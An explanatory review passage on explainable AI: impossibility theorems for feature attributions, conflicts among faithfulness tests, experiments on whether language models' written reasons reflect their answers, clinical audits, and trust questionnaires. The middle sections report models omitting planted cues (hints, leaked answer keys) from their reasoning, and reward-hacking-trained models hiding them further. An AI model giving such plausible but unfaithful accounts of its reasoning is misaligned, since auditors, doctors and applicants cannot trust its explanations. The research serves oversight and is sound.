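$$\Pr_{S}\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

Here $S$ is a random sample of people, and $\mathcal F|_S$ is the set of patterns of predictions that the models in $\mathcal F$ could make for them. The condition requires some chance that the explanation rules out at least one of these patterns. This is easy to meet, since it is enough for the explanation to tell us something about people almost identical to the applicant.

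Many common explanations do not meet this standard. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000, her risk is 40%, and the lender reports that the risk falls by 1 percentage point per extra £1,000 of income. If she knows only that the model is a smooth function, she can infer nothing from this about her risk at any other income. Any smooth model that scores her at 40% can be given the reported slope by bending its curve in a tiny interval around £30,000, without changing its predictions for anyone in the sample.

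A limit on how fast the slope can change makes it possible to bound the effect of a larger change in income. If each extra £1,000 of income can change the slope by at most 0.1, a rise of £10,000 must lower her risk by between 5 and 15 points. Capping only the steepness of the slope does not help, because the slope could still reverse a pound away.

SHAP can be defeated too, though it looks harder to defeat because it draws on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Günther and colleagues study the version that fills in missing inputs using all applicants. Its values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one input value with the applicant. If the inputs vary continuously, another applicant chosen at random almost certainly shares none. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore place each such person in a tiny region of their own, with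 any prediction, and still produce the same SHAP values for the original applicant.

A decision tree with a maximum depth of three has at most eight leaves. If those leaves are chosen to fit the people in a sample, the tree cannot also be made to match arbitrary SHAP values, so the explanation becomes informative. However, the proof assumes continuous inputs, and a count of missed payments is not continuous.

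The negative result holds even for additive models built from deep trees. For these models, SHAP recovers exactly how much each input's contribution differs from its average, so an explanation can be faithful and still uninformative.

For counterfactuals, the result depends on what the lender guarantees. Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. If this is just one case the model approves, a deep tree or an arbitrary continuous function could still refuse an applicant on £45,001. If it is the nearest approved case, the model must refuse every case closer to the applicant's own, which is informative for any model. Günther and colleagues point out that practical search methods do not guarantee the nearest case. A lender could instead report the score at £45,000 and a cap on the model's slope. If that score is 5 points clear of the cut-off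 and can change by at most 1 point per £1,000, the model also approves every income within £5,000 of it.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so an applicant who pooled her letter with a thousand others still could not rule out any pattern of predictions for new people.

The main objection to this definition is that it demands certainty. One bizarre model that fits the evidence counts as much as all the ordinary ones, even though training may rarely produce bizarre models. If so, an explanation could be good evidence without strictly ruling anything out. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their theory to future work, and they accept that explanations help with debugging and exploring data. For high-risk uses, they recommend publishing a guarantee about the model's simplicity or stability along with the explanation.

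### Attributions that do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider two narrower questions: whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responds to that input at all, for example to a watermark on an X-ray. They study attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and the average output over a set of reference cases. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect.

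Two hypothetical models predict risk from income alone. Both put one applicant's risk at 40% and average 10% over all applicants. Near her income of £30,000, predicted risk falls with income in the first model and rises with income in the second. Completeness requires attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so income is assigned 30 points in both models. She cannot tell from this attribution whether a pay rise would lower or raise her predicted risk.

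The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, there is a model that has both, because one can adjust the model far from the applicant until it produces the required attribution. This requires that some reference cases lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood and that the class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, is flexible enough to behave as desired inside the neighbourhood and be piecewise linear outside it.

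Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's conclusion as a test. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly rejecting it when it is absent. Any test based only on the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin toss already achieves 0.5 for each.

Worst cases might be rare, so they also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and moved inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range to see how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed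 gradient method sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. It does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly detect whether the output responds to a small enough change. All the methods also work on linear models.

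Nor does the theorem prevent anyone with access to the model from answering the question directly, by changing the input and running the model again. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ runs at random points within a distance $\delta$ detect a response of at least $\varepsilon$ with

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

and no false alarms. With $L=1$, a 5% change in one input and a response of 1%, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together, and ten pixels need roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. A bank or an auditor can afford that. An applicant who holds only the letter cannot run the model at all, so she has to rely on the attribution.

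Another way to avoid these limits is to score groups of inputs together instead of one input at a time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for grouped attributions. A lender using them could give a single reason that covers both low income and the missed payment.

### Why useful advice cannot always be stable

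Applicants often want an explanation that provides recourse, meaning a change they could make to reverse the decision. It also seems fair to give nearly identical applicants nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no explanation method can meet both requirements.

We can treat an explanation as an arrow that starts at the applicant's current data. The explanation provides recourse if the arrow points towards a change that she can make and that achieves her goal. It is robust if the arrow changes continuously as her data change.

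Suppose a lender approves loans of up to 12 months or at least 24 months and refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the length they request by at most 8 months. Someone who asks for 15 months can succeed only by shortening the loan, and someone who asks for 21 months only by lengthening it. Between 16 and 20 months, either change would work. The advice can be written as a number that is negative for "shorten" and positive for "lengthen". If this number changes without jumps as the requested length increases, it must equal zero somewhere between 16 and 20 months, and an applicant who requests that length gets no advice even though either change would work. Avoiding the zero requires a jump, which gives opposite advice to two applicants whose requests differ by a day.

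The proof uses this argument in one dimension and then extends the example to models with more inputs. The model can be as simple as a quadratic function. Fokkema and colleagues also built a photo checker that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected portrait, LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods produced flat maps, although the checker would have accepted the portrait with a darker background.

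Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, because the purpose of such an explanation is to provide recourse. Counterfactual explanations already lack robustness, but they always provide recourse where it exists. Under weak conditions, they change abruptly only at points where two or more approved cases are tied for nearest. Such points are rare, but many applicants may be close to one.

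The theorem covers methods that return a single recommendation. A lender could instead list all the options, telling the 18-month applicant that she may shorten or lengthen the loan. Such a list can change gradually even where a single recommendation cannot. The conflict also disappears if the approved cases form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two approved applications would be approved. The nearest approved case is then unique and changes gradually with the application. Linear models meet this condition, but few complex ones do. An auditor who marks down every jump in a lender's advice may therefore penalise advice that works.

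### Importance for inputs unrelated to the outcome

The theorems so far concern what an explanation reveals about a model. Doctors and lenders often also want to learn about the world, such as whether a highlighted input is a sign of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that most attribution methods cannot support such conclusions. It proposes a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give an input non-zero importance only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome.

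Suppressor variables, such as the blank corner of an X-ray that helps a model correct for exposure, break this rule. In a simplified version of one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a patient's blood pressure $B$ is the sum of a disease effect $Y$ and a baseline $A$ that depends on age, and the disease is unrelated to age. The best possible model is

$$Y=B-A$$

A model that subtracts an age baseline from blood pressure gives both the same weight. Haufe and colleagues review proofs that gradients, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all attribute importance to suppressors, which are inputs like this baseline that improve a prediction only by correcting another input. Simple models have this problem too. Anyone can read this subtraction, but a doctor could still mistake age for a risk factor.

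Removal tests cannot catch the mistake. Deleting age makes the model's predictions worse, so an explanation that names age passes.

Haufe and colleagues point out that attributions also leave an auditor unsure why a model gives weight to race or sex. A credit model that gives weight to race may be using it to predict default or to remove the effect of race from another input.

They recommend that researchers first establish what users need to know, then state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. Some methods already satisfy the association property under stated conditions. One of them, Pattern, relates a linear model to each input separately and gives suppressors no importance.

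The property has its own drawbacks, however. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs the explanation to include suppressors. The property is also defined for one input at a time. Suppose a disease strikes people who carry exactly one of two genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the other. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, so a method with the property would have to give both genes zero importance, even though together they determine who falls ill.

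### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Data scientists often disagree about the same model because they use different explanation methods. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) kept the method, SHAP, fixed and varied the model. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model, logistic regression, on 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. The study then compared the SHAP rankings for each pair of models, using only the cases where all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction (about 68% of the total).

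In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. 77% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three inputs, which people would read first.

According to SHAP values, XGBoost, a tree-based model, rated defendants in the COMPAS data high-risk mainly because of prior convictions, while the logistic regression did so mainly because of age. On census records used to predict income, the logistic regression's top three inputs consistently included sex, while XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag only the logistic regression, although both models made the same predictions for the people compared.

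Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between inputs. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value depends only on that input, while in a tree, the effect of one input can depend on another. According to a theorem in the paper, the gap will persist even with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction.

Model type probably explains only part of why models disagree. In a controlled comparison on identical data, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while pairs of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds matched perfectly. But XGBoost's default settings involve no randomness, so the different seeds probably produced the same model twice. In another experiment, neural networks disagreed substantially with one another in 34% of comparisons, not far below the 40% to 49% for models of different types.

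Each explanation in these results may still be faithful to its own model. The models agreed only on the yes-or-no prediction, while SHAP explains their scores, which could have been quite different. It would be a mistake to treat the reasons for one model's prediction as facts about the applicant, or to assume that they would hold for any accurate model.

An auditor who checks a single model can establish whether the reasons in a lender's letters match the model that made the decisions. That finding doesn't apply to any other model the lender switches to, even one that is equally accurate and makes the same decisions. The auditor would also need to see the models the lender rejected to tell whether it had several such models and picked the one whose reasons looked most innocent.

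Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same case. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. A low average could warn an auditor that a reason depends on the choice of model. It would be a poor reason to withhold a faithful explanation from an applicant, because the decision to refuse her came from only one of those models.

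### Why better measurement cannot settle what faithfulness requires

Even with one model and one explanation, tests of faithfulness conflict. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is because faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves important details open. To turn it into a test, someone has to make three choices, which they set out in one formula:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

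Here $e$ is the explanation and $s$ is the model's score. The first choice is $\nu$, which determines the altered cases $\omega$ that the tester compares with the real one. The second is the assessment $\ell$, a rule for which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The third is the aggregation $\mathcal A$, which combines the assessments into one number.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing tests in this form and show that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. This form lets us compare the tests one choice at a time. For instance, comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons. PGI also uses a different assessment, and faithfulness correlation also uses a different aggregation.

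The tests define different quantities, so better measurement will not necessarily bring their results together. Even with a perfectly known model and no sampling error, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two letters in opposite orders.

The second argument does not depend on the formula. An explanation's accuracy depends on what it claims, and a list of reasons does not determine which claim the lender is making. "Missed payment and high debt" could mean that the applicant's score depended on these two factors, or that they would have been enough on their own to produce it. No measurement of the model can show which the lender meant. Shanklin and colleagues look for the answer in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, using US credit notices as an example.

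Once the lender has settled on a claim, measurement can still show whether it is true and whether a proposed test can detect errors in it. PGI's failure to detect shuffled explanations, for example, is a defect whatever the purpose. Shanklin and colleagues also allow that some choices, such as what to substitute for a removed input, may be part of either the claim or the measurement technique, depending on the setting.

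Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests share a common standard, but their formula admits only tests based on the model's scores. This makes their case weaker against people who call an explanation faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation, whatever happens to the score when inputs change. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to tests of attributions and lists of inputs. Checking for a match with the internal computation would require looking inside the model, which none of the eight tests does.

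## Testing the written reasons that language models give

A lender that asks a language model to assess a loan application gets a recommendation and usually a paragraph of reasons. The model generates these reasons one likely word at a time, as it does all its text, whereas software computes an attribution from a model by a fixed procedure. Because the model learned from human writing, its reasons will usually sound sensible whether or not they have anything to do with the recommendation.

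A language model generates each word from all the text so far, so the reasons it writes might have helped to produce its answer only if they come first. Researchers call reasons written before the answer a chain of thought. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, usually keep them separate from the final answer.

Rubrics for grading doctors' written reasoning generally assume that the explanation is part of the reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that this assumption needs testing for language models, and calls faithfulness the clearest gap in existing rubrics. As with attributions, nobody has a correct explanation to compare the text with. Gradient-based methods can't be used on many of these models because they are too large or proprietary. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*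 (2024), researchers have therefore estimated faithfulness by changing the input and observing how the output changes.

### Changing the facts of the case

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

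They turned this idea into a general test and applied it to 30 patient cases from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. A second language model listed the facts in each question and rewrote the question without one of them. The model under test then answered each version 50 times. The effect of a fact $C$ is how much the answers shift without it:

$$\text{effect}(C)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x^{\setminus C})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

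Here $Y$ is the answer, $x$ is the original question, $x^{\setminus C}$ is the question without the fact, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning they are identical. Matton and colleagues also counted how often the explanations presented each fact as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these counts and the facts' effects on the answers, so a model scores well if its explanations mostly cite the facts that change its answers.

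GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

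In this case, even the facts that most influenced GPT-4o had effects of only about 0.04. Its low score of 0.13 therefore comes from comparing the facts it mentioned with differences in effect that hardly mattered.

A single score also doesn't show what the explanations leave out. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.56. But GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the apparent influence of safety training, which made the model decline to choose between two people when the question mentioned something like their wealth. A lender worried about discrimination might reasonably prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score.

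Simpler versions of the test remove a cited fact and check only whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 MedQA questions and quote the words that each step of their reasoning relied on. They then blacked out one quotation at a time, which changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

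Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. Removing a concept changed the answer for 23.3% of the cited concepts. In one case, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Removing the facial abnormalities made no difference, but the answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or an underactive parathyroid. However, the last two were the model's conclusions, not findings in the printed case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

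Low pass rates do not prove that the explanations are false. Exam cases, like credit records, can contain redundant information. When several clues point to the same diagnosis, a model may not need any particular one.

High pass rates are also ambiguous. Bolla and colleagues found that concepts cited for wrong answers passed more often than those cited for correct ones (40% against 21%). They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then supply plausible reasons. But unstable answers would produce the same pattern, because if any edit changes an answer, any concept cited for it will pass. This explanation fits their finding that pass rates were lower for questions that a model answered consistently. In the newborn case, merely rewording the question also changed GPT-4o-mini's answer in one of three attempts. Removing uncited text for comparison would help to separate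 the two explanations.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a result from exam questions will hold for its discharge notes.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasons

Researchers can also plant an influence that the explanation ought to mention. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. In lending, the cue might be a note in the file that the branch manager expects a refusal.

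*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this approach. Its cues included a suggested answer and worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six kinds of cue on reasoning models. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the cue 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

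*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. The share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the cue more often.

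These rates depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the other, a keyword search accepted any mention of the cue, and only the remaining cases went to a panel of three language models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
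|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models disclosed the professor's opinion less often than almost any other cue under the first method, but most often under the second. The wording of the cue probably also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its result from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

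The final answers, which a refused applicant would be more likely to see than the chain of thought, mostly didn't mention the cues. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a brief answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. With many recent commercial models, even researchers see only a summary of the chain of thought, which may omit a cue that the full version mentioned.

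Afolabi and colleagues found worse results on medical exam questions, to which they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini still chose the suggested answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. Following an explicit hint is unsurprising in a system trained to follow instructions. The more serious problem for a doctor is an explanation that presents the hinted diagnosis as a conclusion from the symptoms.

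Tests with wrong cues may also make models' explanations look more trustworthy than they are. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A referral letter usually suggests a sensible diagnosis, so a model could often rely on it without any sign of this in the explanation.

### Altering the chain of thought

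A cue test shows whether a model's written reasons leave something out. Researchers can edit those reasons to find out whether they contributed to the answer. Suppose a model writes that an applicant missed a payment, that this makes default likely, and that the bank should refuse the loan. A tester replaces the first statement with "the applicant has never missed a payment" and has the model continue from there. If the model still recommends refusal, its recommendation may not have depended on that statement.

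Lanham and colleagues ran the founding experiments of this kind on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them. The models' answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Neither outcome is conclusive. An answer may stay the same because the model ignored the text, or because it detected the inserted mistake and worked from the original file. If the answer changes, the text affected it, but the text may still omit part of the reason for the answer. For example, a model biased against a postcode could write a harsh account of the applicant's debts, without mentioning the postcode, and then base its recommendation on that account.

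*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes other research that examined models' internal activity and found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep generating reasoning. Editing the later steps of that reasoning would not change the answer.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by having the model translate the question into a short program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the computer got from the translated question to the answer, but the model could still mistranslate the question. This method would suit a bank's affordability rule but not an open-ended judgement about a patient.

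### Checking a report claim by claim

Some systems use a language model only to describe another model's prediction. An auditor can then split the description into individual claims and check each one. Kamalov (2026) did this in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* for models that predict whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. An attribution method related to SHAP scored each type of test, and a language model turned the scores into a short report for a memory clinic.

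Patients often have not had some of the more expensive tests. Kamalov took people with complete records and hid every combination of four tests: a brain MRI, an amyloid PET scan, spinal fluid measurements and a genotype. Restoring a hidden test showed how it would have affected the prediction. Four language models wrote 51,200 reports from 40 people's records, under four sets of instructions and five ways of handling missing data.

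With the least restrictive instructions, the three smaller, open-weight models acknowledged missing tests 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests in the instructions raised this to 88%. Doctors also want to know whether ordering a missing test is worthwhile. When a model claimed that a missing test would change the assessment, Kamalov counted the claim as correct if restoring the test moved the predicted probability by at least 0.10. Without a checking step, the open-weight models' claims were right 27% to 41% of the time. The attribution scores contain no information about what a missing test would show, so the models were in effect guessing.

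Kamalov then added software that checked each claim and sent those that failed back to the model for revision, with the reason, up to three times. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for the fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures measure the models and the software together, since telling a model that its yes-or-no claim is wrong reveals the right answer.

The software did much worse on claims about direction, such as whether a test result raised or lowered the risk. In a sample of 50 reports, a language model found 27 with at least one wrong direction or misstated fact about the patient, and a physician confirmed its annotations. The software flagged none of the 27. In a larger sample, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while language models acting as judges found 8,615 about direction alone. The judges rated 86% to 88% of the open-weight models'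 direction claims as correct, whatever the instructions, compared with at least 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5 warrants some caution because the judges were also Claude models.

A correct direction claim shows only that the report matches the attributions, which were themselves flawed. Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to tests that the model was not given. Even a report that copied those scores accurately would give a doctor evidence from a scan that never took place.

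### A clinical audit in full

In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked both the claims in an explanation and their influence on the prediction. Their system, Cedar, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict outcomes such as high blood pressure in children with diabetes. It uses data from the first 18 months of follow-up to predict the child's state at 24 months. In its main step, the model writes a probability, then a table of values from the child's chart, and then its reasoning. Because the table comes after the probability, it cannot have influenced it, so the audit tested whether the chart values listed in the table had influenced the probability.

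The researchers first compared 70,246 cited values with the charts. Only four failed to match, so Cedar clearly did not invent its evidence. The check was somewhat lenient, though, because it accepted any value within 0.5 or 5% of the true one, whichever was larger. One treatment goal for these children is an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) below 7%, but a table that gave 6.8% for a child whose real value was 7.2% would have passed.

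To test influence, they randomly chose up to ten patients for each outcome. This gave 70 records from children with type 2 diabetes, containing 2,050 citations, and 40 from children with type 1, containing 1,046. They hid parts of each record, ran the main step again and compared the probabilities. When they hid a single citation, they counted a change in probability of at least 0.10 as an effect.

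| What they hid | Type 2 diabetes | Type 1 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| One citation at a time | 8% of citations had an effect | 5% of citations had an effect |
| Everything Cedar had not cited | Probability moved by 0.05 on average | Probability moved by 0.05 on average |

More than nine in ten citations therefore failed when tested alone. As with the exam questions, this could mean that the cited values were irrelevant or that other values carried the same information. Palacios and colleagues also hid several citations together, starting with those Cedar had ranked most important. Hiding the top one moved the probability by 0.11 on average, and hiding the top ten moved it by 0.32. Hiding ten values at random moved it by only 0.065.

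The random comparison is the most valuable part of the audit because it rules out the possibility that Cedar's predictions change whenever any data are missing. The leading citations do matter as a group. But Cedar cited nearly 30 values per record, and the results provide little evidence about the other 20. Such a long list also makes the second test in the table, a version of sufficiency, easier to pass. A doctor cannot reliably learn from the list which two or three facts decided the prediction.

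Two specialists who co-wrote the study also read the tables and reasoning for 63 predictions without seeing the probabilities. One inferred the same prediction as Cedar in 92% of cases, and the other in 89%. Cedar was wrong in 31 of the 63 cases, and at least one specialist made the same mistake in 29 of those. The explanations were easy to follow but gave the specialists little chance of noticing an error.

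### What partly faithful reasons are good for

Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring even if it does not match the model's internal computation, as long as it is related to the behaviour the monitor is looking for. An auditor who finds "the branch manager expects a refusal" in a chain of thought has a lead to follow up, even if most chains of thought would have left it out.

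The value of such leads grows with the number of cases. Suppose the manager's note changed ten decisions and each chain of thought had a 25% chance of mentioning it, the rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the chances were independent, an auditor who read all ten would find at least one mention with probability

$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 0.94$$

An applicant who sees only the reasoning for her own refusal has a 25% chance, so explanations that are useful to a regulator can be nearly useless to her.

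This calculation fails when explanations omit the same thing every time. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models' chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Even at 2%, an auditor who checked ten cases would have only an 18% chance of finding a mention.

Real decisions are harder to audit because nobody has planted a cue, so auditors have to guess what to look for. Young notes that Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning without planted cues, so the problem is not limited to artificial tests. An auditor who suspects that a particular input influenced a decision should change that input and rerun the model, as well as read the reasons it gave.

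## Questionnaires and interviews about trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, because testing a model cannot show whether a refused applicant believes the explanation in her letter or whether a doctor feels able to depend on a heatmap. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The answers record an attitude, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) distinguishes from reliance, such as how often people follow a model's advice.

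The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question about it. This is quick, but respondents may understand the word "trust" differently, and researchers cannot check this from one answer. Most questionnaires therefore ask respondents to rate several statements, and researchers average the ratings.

### The main questionnaires

AI researchers most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote in 2000 for automated systems in general. Five of its 12 statements express distrust. To get a single score, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a high number always means more trust, and then average all 12 ratings. Körber's 2019 questionnaire covers six dimensions, including how reliable and understandable the system is, what its developers intend, and how readily the respondent trusts machines in general.

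*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed two questionnaires for systems that explain themselves. One measures explanation satisfaction, or how well users feel they understand the system. The other measures trust and takes most of its statements from a study of cruise control. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) shortened Jian's questionnaire to the three statements that performed best for AI systems.

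| Questionnaire | Sample statements | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jian | "I am wary of the system"; "The system is dependable" | 12 statements rated 1 to 7; one average, or separate averages for trust and distrust |
| Körber | "The system state was always clear to me"; "The developers are trustworthy" | 19 statements rated 1 to 5; an average for each dimension |
| Explanation satisfaction | "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail" | 8 statements rated 1 to 5; one average |
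| Trust in explainable AI | "The outputs of the tool are very predictable" | 8 statements rated 1 to 5; one average |
| Short form of Jian | "I can trust the AI assistant"; "The AI assistant is reliable" | 3 statements rated 1 to 7; one average |

The two older questionnaires have gaps in their development. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in a catalogue of questionnaires on human–robot interaction, notes that the developers tested single words and then used full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. A companion review, the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), confirms that Körber reported tests of reliability and validity. But Körber added two statements after the analysis, so the tests did not cover those two.

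### Whether the answers are consistent

Researchers usually judge a questionnaire's reliability by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to its statements agree with one another. If the ratings of each statement vary by about the same amount, then

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of statements and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Perfect agreement gives 1, and many researchers accept anything above 0.70.

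Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, obtained values close to that threshold. They asked 196 people to imagine choosing an image-recognition system for a company. One group saw only accuracy percentages, while the other also saw a visual map of the images the model was uncertain about. Both groups then rated the explanation on a German version of Jian's questionnaire. Alpha was 0.729 for the five trust statements and 0.684 for the five distrust statements, and the two scores had a correlation of -0.6. (Elsewhere the paper gives the first alpha as 0.788.)

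By the formula, these alphas correspond to average correlations between statements of only about 0.35 and 0.30. Using ten trust statements instead of five would raise alpha from 0.73 to 0.84, even if the added statements were no better than the original ones.

A very high alpha can also be a sign that the statements are redundant. The three-statement short form has an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between statements, so respondents are in effect answering the same question three times. Alpha also doesn't show what the statements measure. Ten statements about how professional a bank's letter looks could have an excellent alpha without measuring trust at all.

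### Whether the questions measure trust

A questionnaire has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they check whether the scores follow the patterns they would expect of trust. For example, people should give a system lower trust scores after seeing it fail.

Scharowski and colleagues showed each of 1,485 US residents a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, with one system working well and the other failing. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On Jian's trust statements, the chatbot averaged 4.57 out of 7 when it worked and 2.00 when it failed. McGrath and colleagues found similar differences using written descriptions of several systems. A medical diagnosis app scored 4.66 when it had performed well and 2.66 when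 it had performed badly.

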